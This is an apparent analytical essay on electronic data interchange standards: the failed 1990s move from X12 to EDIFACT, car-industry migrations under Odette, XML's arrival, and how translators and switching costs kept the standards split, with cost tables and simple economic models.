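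The price in the City Garages order, 14.25, is an example. EDIFACT's code AAA marks it as a net price. X12 also has a field for the basis of a price, and X12's own sample order fills it in, but the City Garages order leaves it blank. A converter going from X12 to EDIFACT has to insert AAA or another code without evidence for it. If it inserts AAA and 14.25 was a list price before a discount, the EDIFACT order will be valid but will wrongly label the price as net.

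It can even be unclear which message to convert to. Schumacher (1998), in *X.12 to EDIFACT cross-reference*, asked an EDI mailing list which EDIFACT message best matched X12's 856, the notice a supplier sends when it ships goods. William Kammerer, of the EDI software company Foresight, recommended DESADV, the despatch advice. Peter Wilman, a British consultant, compared the definition of the 856 with the EDIFACT messages and decided the closest was IFCSUM, a summary for consolidated freight. Kammerer then pointed to a Texas Instruments table that paired the 856 with DESADV and gave IFCSUM no X12 equivalent, though he called the 856 and DESADV only "roughly" equivalent. A user at Micron Technology reported that DESADV had worked very well in place of the 856.

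This was one short discussion, and in practice companies clearly favoured DESADV. But Wilman reached a different answer even with the official definitions in front of him. Companies that used DESADV for this purpose knew something the definitions had not made clear to him.

Codes cause trouble even when everyone agrees on the message. In a VDA schedule, ST means a piece. In X12, it can mean the party to ship to, and it is also the tag that starts a message. VDA's date fields don't always hold dates: 333333 marks a backorder, 444444 means the buyer needs the parts immediately, and 555555 means the quantities after it are weekly or monthly totals. A converter that discarded 555555 as an invalid date would turn a month's demand into a delivery for a single day.

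The truck maker Scania had to change codes when it moved from an older ODETTE ship notice to the car industry's global version of DESADV. Scania (2022) lists the changes, one of which replaced "consignee" with "ship to". The two are often the same company, but they may differ if a warehouse operator receives goods on a factory's behalf.

### Options, subsets and versions within one standard

Two companies that use EDIFACT can still fail to read each other's orders. IBM's *Purchase Order Components for EDIFACT* lists only three mandatory segments in the body of an order: the opening segment, a date and a section marker. An order could therefore comply with the standard without naming a buyer or a product. The 1988 syntax also allows either a comma or a point as the decimal mark, so one company may write 14,25 and another 14.25.

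Industries deal with this by defining subsets. GS1's *EANCOM® 2002 S3 Part II ORDERS Purchase order message* is a subset of the United Nations order for everyday trade in goods, and retailers are its main users. It is still large. The structure chart in another edition, GS1's *EANCOM® 2002 S4 Part II ORDERS Purchase order message* (2014), lists 98 segments, including the envelope. GS1 Austria's *ECR-Austria/EANCOM 2002 Syntax 3 ORDERS* (2021) is a subset of EANCOM for the Austrian retail trade and cuts the order to 17 segments.

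The electronics industry added another level. Texas Instruments' *Implementation Guideline Traditional Purchase Order* (1998) starts from a guide that European, Japanese and American industry associations had developed from the United Nations message. The guide's "core" segments were meant to cover about 80 percent of the industry's ordering needs. Texas Instruments then made its own selection from the guide. Each pair of companies still had to decide several points, such as whether a change request should repeat the whole order or only the changed lines, and what to do if both changed the same line at once.

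Company guides can also depart from the standard they implement. The DELINS schedule above includes the segments that ODETTE makes mandatory, but it would fail Adient's rules because Adient requires four more that ODETTE leaves optional, including one for the total quantity received so far. Adient also uses a free-text field for warehouse coordinates, which a program written for the general standard might treat as a comment. Even within Adient's guide, the code for pieces is PCE in the code list but PI in the sample message.

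Formats with fixed field positions still need such guides. VDA calls for one record of basic data per part number and plant. Volkswagen's *Lieferabruf VDA 4905/1* (2006) requires a separate record for each combination of part number, plant, order number and unloading point, so a part that goes to two docks at one plant needs two records.

Some codes only refer to a private agreement. AAFES's *ORDERS (D.96A)* (2006), from the organization that runs shops on American military bases, uses the code ZZZ with payment terms and shipping instructions written as text. GS1's annotated order uses the same code for free text whose meaning the partners agree on. A parser will accept ZZZ from any sender, but the recipient has to know the agreement to act on it.

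An MCP tool description is more like a company's implementation guide than like EANCOM, because each toolmaker writes its own. The main difference is that the description comes with the tool, whereas an EDI programmer had to get the guide and write code for it in advance.

EDI formats also come in different versions, which multiplies the number of possible combinations. The website of Stylus Studio, a software tool, lists 24 editions of the ORDERS message between 1993 and 2004. According to ISO/TC 154, version 4 of the syntax is not fully compatible with version 3, partly because it changed the default separators. A company's revisions to its own guide can also cause incompatibilities. When Texas Instruments updated its guide, it removed nine units of measure, including the gram, the kilogram and the litre, so a supplier's program could no longer rely on those codes. Many users avoid such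 problems by staying on old editions. itek's *ORDERS* (2025), a German specification reissued in September, still uses a directory from 1996 and version 3 of the syntax.

### Does each trading relationship need its own standard?

Damsgaard and Truex argue that companies renegotiate a standard as they trade, and they regard this variation as permanent. They treat EDI standards as a form of language that develops in use, unlike more stable technical standards. They conclude that EDI can never produce an "Esperanto" for communication between institutions, and that standards should instead supply a basic grammar that users can adapt.

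Narrow industry guides are a good test of this argument, because they would save little work if every pair of companies had to negotiate the standard afresh. Such guides have lasted and spread. Odette and its American and Japanese counterparts maintain a shared data model and EDIFACT guidelines for the car industry, and Odette reports that they are used extensively worldwide. Odette promotes these guidelines, so its account is not neutral, but Scania's ship notice builds on them.

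Adient's DELINS guide also looks far more settled than continual negotiation would suggest. Its revision history runs from 2000 to 2016, but the message itself last changed in 2009. The 2016 revision only replaced Johnson Controls' name and logo with Adient's. One 2003 revision even brought a field back into line with the ODETTE standard.

Still, the guides do not eliminate local agreements. The electronics guide aimed to cover only 80 percent of the industry's needs, and Scania had to write its own specification on top of the global one. Damsgaard and Truex are right that companies cannot get the full meaning of a message from the standard alone. Their account fits less well where partners already share business practices, or where a large buyer gives all its suppliers the same guide. In those cases, most of the negotiation happens once for an industry and again for each large buyer, and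 each pair of companies has only the remaining details to settle.

The guides that make trade easier within a group can make it harder between groups. GS1's annotated order identifies the product by its bar code number, in the LIN segment. Ford's sample order identifies parts by Ford's own part numbers, in the PIA segment. Both are EDIFACT purchase orders, but a program that looks for the product only where GS1's sample has it would not find the part numbers in Ford's order.

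## The attempts to merge the EDI standards

X12 and EDIFACT could express the same things, so maintaining both looked wasteful. In the 1990s the X12 committee planned to give up its own standard, a change people called a migration or an alignment. According to Garguilo and Markovitz, the committee adopted EDIFACT's syntax and messages for its future work rather than trying to harmonize the two designs. American users would therefore have to make nearly all the changes.

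### The vote of 1992

In November 1992, X12's members voted to make EDIFACT their only standard after the release of X12's version 4, which they expected in 1997. Nearly 80 percent were in favour, according to *国際EDIの動向と日本企業の対応* (Mizoguchi, 1993), an article on international EDI and how Japanese companies were responding. Mizoguchi, who worked for the electronics company NEC and promoted EDIFACT, adds that the result shocked people in Japan who had assumed the United States would never switch and had expected to keep Japan's own formats without American pressure.

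The size of the members' majority for EDIFACT is surprising. Six months before the vote, in May 1992, very few people came to the EDIFACT sessions at the largest American EDI conference, where Mizoguchi gave a keynote speech. One likely reason for the large majority is that the vote didn't commit anyone to spending money for about five years.

There were good arguments for the change. Aronoff and Hsing thought that two committees working on the same problem diluted the effort, and that the United Nations should lead a joint effort because its mandate was global. Mizoguchi considered EDIFACT the tidier design. X12 had grown out of separate industry standards, and its messages had about 70 different opening segments. An X12 purchase order opens with BEG and an invoice with BIG, for example, while EDIFACT uses BGM for both. X12 also had about 100 data elements for dates, while EDIFACT had one.

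A tidy design mostly helps people who are about to write their first program. A company with working X12 software had already paid to handle that standard's untidy design, and it would have to pay again to switch to a tidier one.

### The 1995 plan and the 1998 ballot

The members approved a detailed plan for the move in January 1995 and changed it at a meeting in February. NIST lists the main features of the changed plan:

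- The committee could submit drafts in either syntax for approval as American national standards.
- Version 4 of X12 would go ahead, based on the last main release of version 3.
- After version 4, the committee would continue "for a period of time" to develop and publish messages in X12 syntax.
- In 1998 the members would vote on whether to stop developing X12 messages. If they did not approve this, a three-year cycle would repeat until nobody was developing new ones.

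EDIFACT was still the official destination, since the cycle of ballots could end only with a vote to stop developing X12. But the plan reversed the default. The 1992 decision would have ended X12 development after version 4 unless the members changed their minds, while the 1995 plan let it continue unless they voted to end it. Garguilo and Markovitz write that the committee did this to "appease" reluctant users. The change also removed the deadline, so companies could put off the work without the risk of being late.

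X12's *Release Schedule* lists publications and approvals but not votes on termination, so it is unclear from the schedule how the members voted in 1998, or whether they held the ballot on time. The schedule does show that no decision to stop ever took effect. The American National Standards Institute approved version 4 in 1997, the year the members had expected. The committee published the next release in January 1998 and another in January 1999. By February 2025 it had published 68 releases and subreleases since version 4, and the institute had approved four more versions.

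X12 also wrote new messages, so its releases did more than maintain old ones. Cover Pages' *ANSI ASC X12/XML and DISA* (2003), a page from an online archive on markup languages, collects the committee's announcements. In 2002 X12 added a message that lets a mobile phone company find out which tax authorities cover an American postal address, as a federal law of 2000 required. In February 2003 it approved two more, one for reporting damage to transport equipment. The next edition contained 318 message types.

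The alignment work also continued for a time. In the 1998 mailing list discussion that Schumacher started, William Kammerer mentioned that X12 still had a task group for aligning with EDIFACT and had recently updated its table of equivalent messages. The committee was preparing to move to EDIFACT while still publishing new editions of its own standard.

### Why American users stayed with X12

*Towards paperless international trade* reports that about 13,000 American companies used EDI in 1990, compared with an estimated 5,500 in all of Europe. It forecast 30,000 American users by the middle of the decade and 40,000 European users by 1994, so it was reasonable to think that most users would soon be in Europe. But a University of Pittsburgh comparison of the two standards gives a figure of 37,000 X12 users in the United States in 1992. If the American figures are comparable, X12's installed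 base had nearly tripled in the two years before the vote. By the early 2000s, X12 reported that more than 300,000 companies had adopted EDI. The 1992 vote put the move off for five years, and the number of companies that would have to switch kept growing during that time.

Many of these companies would also have gained little from the move. An American grocer with American suppliers did not need a format that a French customs office could read. A company with many foreign partners had more to gain, but it could add EDIFACT for those partners and keep X12 for the rest.

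The installed base does not explain why companies new to EDI also chose X12. Some joined partners who already used it, and others had no choice because the EDIFACT message they needed did not exist. The Pittsburgh comparison counts only 43 standard EDIFACT messages in 1994, with 14 more in development. The gap was widest in health care.

Aronoff and Hsing proposed filling this gap by having the EDIFACT organization convert X12's health-care messages into its own syntax and adopt them wholesale. Nothing in the two designs prevented this, and the 1995 plan called for equivalent EDIFACT messages. Aronoff and Hsing named a "not designed here" prejudice as the obstacle. In health care, the chance largely passed when *Health Insurance Reform* (2000), a rule from the US health department (HHS), set standards for eight electronic transactions, most of them X12's.

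Moving to EDIFACT would also have changed how American companies got a standard amended. In X12 they belonged to a national committee that met three times a year, worked by consensus and could publish new drafts after each meeting. In EDIFACT, technical proposals from the United States went through the Pan American EDIFACT Board, which was separate from X12 and coordinated the national bodies of North, Central and South America, and a United Nations working party made the decision. An American insurer that wanted a new message would no longer have voted on it directly and would have had to rely on delegates to take up its case at two higher levels.

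This must have mattered most for messages useful only in the United States, such as the tax look-up for mobile phone companies. Delegates from other regions had little reason to spend time on these. The international process was also slow. Some changes that European car makers requested took two years to come into use. By 2003, X12 could add a code in as little as six weeks, according to MHL News' *ASC X12 Develops & Enhances X12 EDI & XML Standards*.

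The installed base is the best explanation for the retreat of 1995, because Garguilo and Markovitz gave it at the time. The missing messages explain why some companies could not have moved even if they had wanted to. There is less direct evidence that the international process put companies off, but it did make the missing messages harder to supply. Aronoff and Hsing also saw a more general problem, a frequent "disconnect" between what standards committees decide and what users want. The 1992 vote fits that description, because the members who could change the committee's programme had no power to make tens of thousands of companies rewrite their software.

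### Texas Instruments backs EDIFACT

Some American companies did act on the plan. The chip maker Texas Instruments stopped taking part in X12 development in January 1996 and moved the people and money to EDIFACT. The company's *TI SC's EDIFACT Migration Strategy* gives the aim as a single standard that companies everywhere would accept unconditionally. Texas Instruments also left other regional and industry standards bodies unconnected with EDIFACT and strongly advocated EDIFACT for links with new trading partners.

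Electronics companies buy and sell parts around the world, so Texas Instruments had more to gain from a global format than a grocer or a hospital did. Even so, its policy did not affect X12 links already in use, and Kammerer noted in 1998 that the company's website offered guides for both standards. EDIFACT's share would grow with each new partner, without the cost of rewriting working links. But the company would have to support both formats for as long as its old partners stayed with X12.

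A company that leaves a committee can no longer argue or vote there. If other supporters of EDIFACT also left, the members who decided X12's future in 1998 would have been the ones most attached to it.

### How Odette moved to EDIFACT

European car makers kept their promise to move to EDIFACT in two steps. Odette decided in 1987 to adopt the EDIFACT syntax, which took about two years. In 1990 it announced that it would replace its messages as well. The history by du Rivault and Jeanneau describes the work in detail, though du Rivault was again a participant.

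In January 1991 Odette asked du Rivault, whom the steel maker Sollac had lent to the project full time, to check whether EDIFACT messages suited the car industry. Du Rivault attended a meeting of the European EDIFACT group and reported that the group had corrected the early faults and that only final adjustments remained. Odette's assembly agreed to begin. Two members of Odette's message group then joined the EDIFACT group, one to work on orders and invoices and the other on delivery schedules and shipping notices.

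The organizers assumed that companies would not switch unless they gained something, so they put new functions into the EDIFACT versions. They began with a data model that described, in the industry's own terms, the information that car makers and suppliers need. Logistics staff who knew nothing about EDI could read the model and correct it. The working groups took six months to agree on a first version of the model, and then looked for a place in an EDIFACT message for every item.

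If Odette found no suitable place, it had to ask the EDIFACT organization for a change, and these requests sometimes took two years. It sent them on paper, and many went missing between Europe and the United States. Words with different meanings in British and American English caused further delays.

Odette published the finished guides on CD-ROM. Each had 50 to 300 pages, compared with 10 to 50 for the old ones. Odette also published a migration guide, which gave a subset of the EDIFACT message that did exactly the same job as each old message, so a supplier could change formats without changing how it worked.

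In France, the board of the association GALIA decided that the two big buyers, PSA and Renault, would migrate at the same time, which spared their shared suppliers a long period with one customer on each format. GALIA also held information sessions, answered technical questions and checked that software makers would have their products ready.

Odette published its EDIFACT messages in 1996, six years after the announcement. In 1993, Mizoguchi had called the move essentially complete, at least three years too early.

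The United States lacked several of the conditions that helped Odette. Odette had a small set of messages, all for one industry and based on the same UN guidelines that EDIFACT's designers drew on. A few car makers bought from most of the suppliers and could tell them when to switch. X12's users were spread over dozens of industries, and no buyer or association had influence over all of them.

The old messages stayed in use after the new ones came out. Du Rivault and Jeanneau say companies began using Odette's EDIFACT messages after 1996, but don't say when companies stopped using the originals. Adient's guide to DELINS, the original delivery schedule message, dates from 2021, 25 years after its replacement.

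### The joint automotive forum

By the late 1990s the car industry had four main families of formats: the American subset of X12, the original Odette messages, Odette's EDIFACT messages and VDA. Odette signed a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart, AIAG, in 1999 and with the Japanese associations JAMA and JAPIA in 2000. The organizations agreed to work together on any project that at least two of them accepted.

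They chose EDIFACT as the basis. Their first common guide, for the invoice, came out in 2002, followed by guides for delivery forecasts, just-in-time deliveries, shipping notices, receipts and payments. AIAG thus helped write global EDIFACT messages while most American industry stayed with X12.

The forum's bar code label for parts shipments was much less successful. General Motors proposed a single worldwide label, and the three regions developed one within a year and published the specification in 2003. Du Rivault and Jeanneau reported in 2008 that no car maker had adopted it. They called it "above all" a political project, the first the three regions had done together, and said it did not suit the industry's tighter delivery schedules. GALIA went back to work on a new label, which Odette later approved.

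The label is a reason not to treat an agreement between standards bodies as convergence. AI companies can also sign a joint specification for agent protocols without using it in their products.

In 2005 the forum admitted STAR, a standards group for car dealers, and started developing a common vocabulary that companies could use with either EDIFACT or a newer format, XML. The forum's members planned to move to the United Nations' XML standard once the specifications were ready.

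### The XML standards

XML, or Extensible Markup Language, is a general format in which a label surrounds each piece of data. The price that City Garages wrote in EDIFACT as PRI+AAA:14.25 could look like this in XML:

```
<NetPrice>14.25</NetPrice>
```

XML appeared in 1998, and many people expected it to replace EDI. XML messages are longer than EDI messages, but people can read them more easily and ordinary software can parse them. A comparison in the Cover Pages (2000) listed the use of EDI as "Declining Slowly" and the use of XML as "Emerging Rapidly". It also predicted that companies would share one core purchase order, that each industry would add its own fields to it, and that partners in other industries could usually ignore the additions.

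Three projects were especially ambitious. RosettaNet, a consortium of electronics and computer companies, defined XML messages and the steps trading partners follow to exchange them. OASIS, another consortium, worked with the UN body responsible for EDIFACT to develop ebXML, a general framework for electronic business that included registries where companies could look up standards. OASIS also developed the Universal Business Language (UBL), which defined formats for the business documents themselves.

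XML also gave the EDI committees a second chance to merge their standards. Nobody had an installed base of XML messages to protect, so the committees could design common messages without asking either side to adopt the other's format. X12 began to study converting its messages to XML in February 1998. By March 2001 it had started a joint project with the EDIFACT working group, and in October 2002 it published a 112-page design model that followed the ebXML framework. The model was intended to remove the need for trading partners to agree separately on how to implement a message.

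But other groups did not wait for them. The chemical industry's CIDX, which had written X12 guidelines since 1985, moved to XML before the specification was final, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tearing Down the Tower of Babel*. The same article quotes Louis Blatt, a manager at the software company Peregrine Systems, who had expected XML to provide a single standard but found that "you have as many flavors of XML as you did of EDI". IndustryWeek's *What's a Standard*, written five years after XML appeared, reports that the number of variations was still growing and could make it harder to exchange documents between industries.

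The design of XML made this likely. Anyone can define XML labels for a single document, an application, an industry or the whole world, according to the Cover Pages site. XML therefore settled how to mark the parts of a message, but not what the parts should be. Two industries could both use XML and still disagree about whether a price included a discount.

XML groups often used the older standards to define what their documents meant, so XML took over much of those standards' content, though not their traffic. In ADTmag's *XMLEDI still has a way to go* (2001), Tim Sloane, an analyst at Aberdeen Group, said the groups were reusing the definitions of business forms from X12 and EDIFACT. He also thought that EDI had taught companies how documents move through a supply chain, and that XML suppliers would need the same knowledge.

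The cost of moving also remained. Du Rivault and Jeanneau saw some companies replacing transfers between their own internal systems with XML, while others waited and kept using the EDI links they had paid for. X12 worked on both EDI and XML. At one meeting in 2003, it processed 43 requests to maintain its EDI standard and continued a long list of XML projects.

### The position in 2026

XML added to the older standards more than it replaced them. All seven joint automotive messages listed in Odette's *Digital Messaging resources* still use EDIFACT, although the forum's members planned in 2008 to move to XML. Odette has also worked with the VDA and a vehicle logistics association on 12 EDIFACT messages for shipping finished cars. The same list includes a separate series of XML messages for that task, some of which Odette revised in February 2026.

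XML has been more useful where companies had no EDI to replace. Odette's *Ordering* explains that the organization developed XML versions of its delivery messages to help smaller suppliers further down the supply chain exchange standard messages. UBL is widely used for electronic invoices to public bodies in Europe, many of which previously received invoices on paper.

| Standard | Planned change | Position |
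|---|---|---|
| X12 | Members voted in 1992 to adopt EDIFACT after version 4 | Version 8 in use; a new release in February 2025 |
| Original Odette messages | EDIFACT replacements published in 1996 | DELINS and AVIEXP are now names of EDIFACT guides, but Adient's 2021 guide still uses the old DELINS format |
| VDA 4905 | VDA adopted Odette's messages and later the global ones | Mercedes-Benz still specified it in 2023 |
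| Joint automotive messages | Members planned in 2008 to move to XML | Still EDIFACT; six of the seven reissued in February 2026 |

X12 reports that millions of organizations have systems to support its standards. It no longer presents EDIFACT as its future. Its current programme, neX12, still supports the existing standard and adds a version of X12's definitions that does not depend on any one syntax.

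The car industry has come closer to a single standard, but it still uses more than one edition. Car makers can choose between Odette's current DELINS guide, which uses a 1996 edition of the EDIFACT delivery forecast, and the joint guide, which uses a 2004 edition.

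## How translators and switching costs kept the split in place

In *Survey of Electronic Data Interchange Users and Service Providers in the UK*, Bytheway and Barrington-Brown (1989) predicted that the EDI standards would exist side by side for many years. They thought companies had invested too much in X12 and TRADACOMS to give them up. They had also expected confusion over message formats to hold EDI back, but found that, although it delayed some companies, software could readily translate between the formats.

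INPUT's *The U.S. Electronic Data Interchange Market, 1992-1997* (1992) reported that the same companies were using X12 domestically and EDIFACT across borders. It called standards "a non-issue" for anyone with decent translation software. That was too optimistic, but such software helps explain why the split has lasted. A company that can already reach its foreign partners through a translator gains less from a common standard, so it has less reason to pay for one.

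### Translators and networks as businesses

A company needs a translator even if all its partners use one standard, because its own purchasing program stores data in some other form. Someone has to map the fields, for example by setting the translator to read the third column of the company's file as the quantity. Once a company has the software and people who can do this, adding a second standard mostly means making more maps. Merging X12 and EDIFACT would have spared companies the extra maps, but they would still have needed translators.

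In 1992 more than 40 American companies sold EDI translators. INPUT lists prices from $15,000 to more than $120,000 for mainframe versions and from $600 to $20,000 for smaller computers. Of the 134 EDI users it surveyed, 58 percent had replaced their original translator, nearly always for better performance. A company can replace its translator without consulting anyone, but changing its standard affects all its partners. The switching costs that kept the split in place therefore came mainly from companies' arrangements with one another rather than from the software.

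Value-added networks (VANs) solved a different problem, that of scheduling connections between computers. The retailer British Home Stores had required its top 100 suppliers to connect directly to its central computer. Those suppliers also served other retailers, so it was hard to schedule when all the computers would call one another. With a VAN's mailboxes, the computers no longer had to be ready at the same time.

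Three VANs dominated the British market, and each made money differently, according to Bytheway and Barrington-Brown. INS charged for connection, use and consulting. Istel, which began as the software arm of the car maker Rover, concentrated on selling software. IBM offered a network mainly to sell more computers. INS had 64 percent of users in 1989, but the market was growing so fast that people in the industry joked Istel carried 60 percent of the traffic, INS 60 percent and IBM 10 percent.

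Istel looked for "honeypots", large companies with many suppliers, and persuaded them to adopt EDI. These companies then told their suppliers that they would trade no other way. INS did the same but called the large companies "hubs" and the suppliers "spokes". Rover brought in the parts maker Lucas and the oil company BP, which then brought in British Aerospace and other oil companies. INS became strongest in retail and Istel in cars and engineering, so the networks divided along much the same industry lines as the message standards.

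INPUT estimated that American companies spent $187 million on EDI networks and $102 million on translators in 1992. It counted about 25,000 users, which works out to roughly $7,500 per user for networks and $4,100 for translators.

The VANs also earned something from the split by selling format conversion. But users had been moving this work to their own computers since the mid-1980s because it was cheaper over time, and the VANs could have sold mailboxes and delivery just as well under a single standard. The VANs had a clearer interest in keeping their networks separate. IBM stopped working with INS and Istel on links between their networks, and Bytheway and Barrington-Brown thought IBM preferred proprietary technology that locked in its customers. But by 1992, the main American networks were passing messages to one another.

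### How many converters an industry needs

Suppose companies in an industry use n formats and need to convert any of them into any other. Each format needs a one-way converter to each of the other n − 1, which makes n(n − 1) in all. If everyone instead converts to and from one common format, each existing format needs only two converters, for a total of 2n.

| Number of formats | Joined in pairs, n(n − 1) | Through a common format, 2n |
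|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 21 | 420 | 42 |

The usual argument for a common format, that it reduces the number of converters, is weak when there are only two standards. X12 and EDIFACT need two converters, one in each direction, and translating through a new common format would take four. A common format reduces the number of converters only when there are at least four formats to connect, and the reduction grows quickly after that.

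But no single supplier has to deal with the larger numbers. A parts maker whose 21 customers each have their own requirements needs at most 42 converters, because its internal format already serves as the common one. The waste comes from hundreds of other suppliers to the same customers paying for nearly identical maps. The total cost is easy to overlook because no single company pays all of it.

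### Who paid for conversion

Only one side of a link has to convert, so each side would rather leave it to the other. INPUT describes the cost as a matter for negotiation, but large customers had most of the bargaining power. In INPUT's 1991 survey, 40 percent of users had adopted EDI because customers required or requested it, and only 2 percent because a supplier did. Bytheway and Barrington-Brown estimated that only about 100 of some 2,500 EDI users in Britain had adopted it as a business strategy, and that customers or competitors had pushed the rest into it.

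Some large buyers did pay for their suppliers' links. Ford did so for the network it built in Britain, and INPUT advised large companies to consider giving away software or network services to attract partners. But each buyer was paying for links to its own system, which helped less if a supplier had several large customers and still had to support the other customers' systems.

Even a supplier as large as Texas Instruments had little power to impose its own choice of network or message standard, so in 1989 it was using five networks and four standards. It still cut the time to process an order from ten days to two, but it warned that smaller companies might lack the resources to do the same.

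*Economic Impact of Inadequate Infrastructure for Supply Chain Integration* (White, O'Connor and Rowe, 2004), a study that NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI, describes a large parts maker that paid about $5,000 to add a customer. The customer sent its EDI rules, and an outside software company wrote the code. For a supplier with annual sales of $100 million, $5,000 is 0.005 percent of sales, but for one with sales of $1 million it is 0.5 percent, and the smaller supplier pays again for each large customer with different rules.

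Small suppliers that served several large buyers therefore probably bore the highest cost for their size. White and colleagues concluded that large first-tier suppliers, which sell directly to car makers, bore most of the total dollar cost. These suppliers' links to the car makers were mostly automatic, but many of their own suppliers still used fax, so the first-tier suppliers had to run several systems and retype data. White and colleagues reached few small companies, so their study doesn't establish how heavy the burden was further down the supply chain.

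A small supplier can also avoid the cost by having fewer customers. WardsAuto's *Software Keiretsu* describes the risk that a small supplier might have to depend on one car maker, because each expected suppliers to adapt to its own design software. The supplier would then spend less on software but be in a weaker position if its customer cut orders or demanded lower prices.

Translators also couldn't remove every difference between customers. INPUT reports that one of Detroit's big three car makers put cartons and pallets on the same level of the X12 ship notice, while the other two put cartons inside pallets. The first car maker also wanted extra details, such as the weight of each carton. One of its suppliers had to do more work and gained only a satisfied customer. INPUT also estimated that only 40 percent of companies using standard formats followed them strictly. That estimate is hard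 to reconcile with its view that standards had stopped mattering.

### The RTI estimate of what poor integration cost

White and colleagues estimate that poor integration between companies costs the American car industry just over $5 billion a year and the electronics industry almost $3.9 billion, or about 1.2 percent of the value of shipments in each industry.

The researchers first held nine long interviews to find out how many people companies needed to handle orders, deliveries and payments. They then used internet surveys to estimate how many companies still relied on paper and how many had automated. The car survey covered 46 companies that together made more than half of the industry's sales. For electronics, they used a survey of 22 companies by the RosettaNet consortium. They calculated the totals from national wage and sales figures.

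| How car companies exchanged information | Staff per $100 million of sales | Share of companies | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, fax and telephone | 21.5 | 32% | $2.1 billion |
| Partly integrated, mostly through EDI | 17.2 | 45% | $2.4 billion, plus $58 million for software |
| Well integrated | 6.6 | 23% | $0.5 billion |

These totals cover all poor integration, and competing standards are only one of its causes. The study counted dealings with suppliers and with customers separately, so a company that used EDI with its customers but fax with its suppliers appears in two rows. The $2.1 billion in the first row comes from dealings by paper, fax and telephone, though the variety of formats may have discouraged some companies from automating them.

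The best company in the study, whose staffing White and colleagues used for the third row, received almost all of its 30 million customer transactions in X12. It did well because it had connected its own systems and required its suppliers to use a single website. Two people oversaw its accounting messages for all of North America. Another company had more than 25 planning and logistics systems that could not work together, and a common standard for messages between companies would have left much of that problem unsolved.

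Meeting customers' differing demands could still be expensive. That second company paid about $100,000 a year for translator licences and also kept two people at each plant to deal with systems that important customers insisted on. At the wage rate in the study, two people at one plant would cost about $156,000 a year, more than the licences for the whole company.

White and colleagues write that true interoperability could eliminate almost all of the $5 billion, but their own method implies a saving closer to $3 billion. They describe the best company's staffing as probably a practical minimum, and if every car company reached that level, the industry would still spend about $2.1 billion a year. About half of that saving would come from dealings that already ran mostly on EDI, and incompatible formats would explain only some of that half. The part due to the split between X12 and EDIFACT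 must be smaller still, since most American companies used X12. NIST also had a stake in the result, because it wanted to know whether there was a market failure it could help correct.

An earlier RTI study of the same industry measured the cost of incompatibility more directly, but for design files instead of EDI. *Interoperability cost analysis of the US automotive supply chain* (Tassey, Brunnermeier and Martin, 1999) estimated this cost at $1 billion a year or more, most of it for repairing or re-entering files that the next program could not use.

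### A model of one company's choice

A small model can show how a translator changes the case for switching standards. Suppose a company has h partners in its home region, which all use its standard, and f partners abroad, which use the other one. Exchanging messages with a fully compatible partner is worth v a year. With a translator, the company keeps a share q of that value, because conversion loses some meaning and people must handle the exceptions. Switching to the foreign standard has a one-time cost of c.

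If the company stays, it gets hv from its home partners and qfv from its foreign ones. If it switches alone, it gets full value from the foreign partners but only qhv from the home partners, so its gain per year is

(f − h)(1 − q)v.

If the whole home region switches together, the company keeps full value at home and gains full value abroad. Its gain per year is then

f(1 − q)v.

The table shows a company's results over five years, after paying for the switch. The company has 40 home partners and 10 foreign ones, v is $1,000, and c is $5,000.

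| Share of value the translator keeps (q) | Company switches alone | Whole region switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no translator) | −$155,000 | +$45,000 |
| 0.8 | −$35,000 | +$5,000 |
| 0.9 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| 0.95 | −$12,500 | −$2,500 |

At 0.8, every company would be better off if they all moved, but any company that moved alone would lose heavily. A vote like the one X12 held in 1992 could in principle solve this, if the members then acted on it. At 0.95, the companies would lose money even if they all moved together. Better translators can therefore make a split last longer.

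The move also benefits partners abroad, who pay nothing for it, so their gains count in judging whether the outcome is good. When a translator preserves 95 percent of the value, each home company's foreign partners gain $2,500 in total, which exactly offsets that company's loss. If a translator preserves between 90 and 95 percent, the home region will therefore refuse a move that would benefit the two regions together. Above 95 percent, keeping both standards is cheaper for the two regions combined, and the split is efficient.

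The model also explains why companies new to EDI chose X12. They had no old system to replace, so c was zero. But with a q of 0.8, a newcomer with 40 home partners on X12 would still have lost $6,000 a year by choosing EDIFACT. A company with the opposite mix, 10 home partners and 40 foreign ones, would gain $25,000 over five years by moving alone. This fits Texas Instruments' decision to back EDIFACT.

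The dollar amounts are only illustrative, and the switching cost may be too low. The parts maker in the RTI study paid $5,000 for a single new customer, and a company changing standards might have to redo dozens of links. The joint move looks better over a longer period. At 0.95, for example, it would break even over ten years.

### When translators preserve a split and when they end it

Economists call the situation in the 0.8 row "excess inertia." In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one if companies are unsure what the others want. This cannot happen if companies have complete information and identical preferences, because each can then count on the others to follow.

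American EDI users met neither condition. A grocer with only American suppliers and a chip maker with customers in Asia wanted different things. Members could see from the 1992 vote how many of them favoured EDIFACT, but not how much each would spend on switching to it.

Farrell and Saloner added converters in a later model, from 1992. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) summarizes their surprising result that converters can leave users with less compatibility than they would have had without them. The table above suggests how this can happen. Without a translator, a joint move is worth $45,000 to each company, so both have a strong reason to organize it. A fairly good translator reduces the value of the move to $5,000 each, and the companies may settle for partial compatibility.

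Converters can also make people better off. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* models an established firm and a new competitor with incompatible products. Unless network effects are very large, the two firms agree to offer converters cheaply to all customers. Both firms gain, partly because they compete less on price, and society sometimes gains too. The model assumes that each firm owns its technology, so it applies better to software products than to X12 and EDIFACT, which no company owned.

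Choi's own model covers who buys the converters and when. In it, all new users choose a new technology because it is so much better, and a converter bought by either group helps both. The older users wait until the yearly benefit of a converter covers the yearly interest on its price. Suppose a converter costs $5,000 and interest is 5 percent, or $250 a year. If 50 new users arrive each year and a link to each is worth $1 a year, the older users will buy after five years. Buying after two and a half years would be best for the two groups together, because the new users benefit too, but the older users ignore that benefit.

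If the installed base is large enough when the new technology arrives, the new users buy the converters instead. They keep buying them even after they outnumber the older users, because each newcomer still wants to reach the old network and can't wait for its members to act. Foreign suppliers were in a similar position when they had to support X12 to sell to American buyers. But in EDI a buyer's power over its suppliers usually mattered more than the size of either network, and Choi's model has no powerful buyers.

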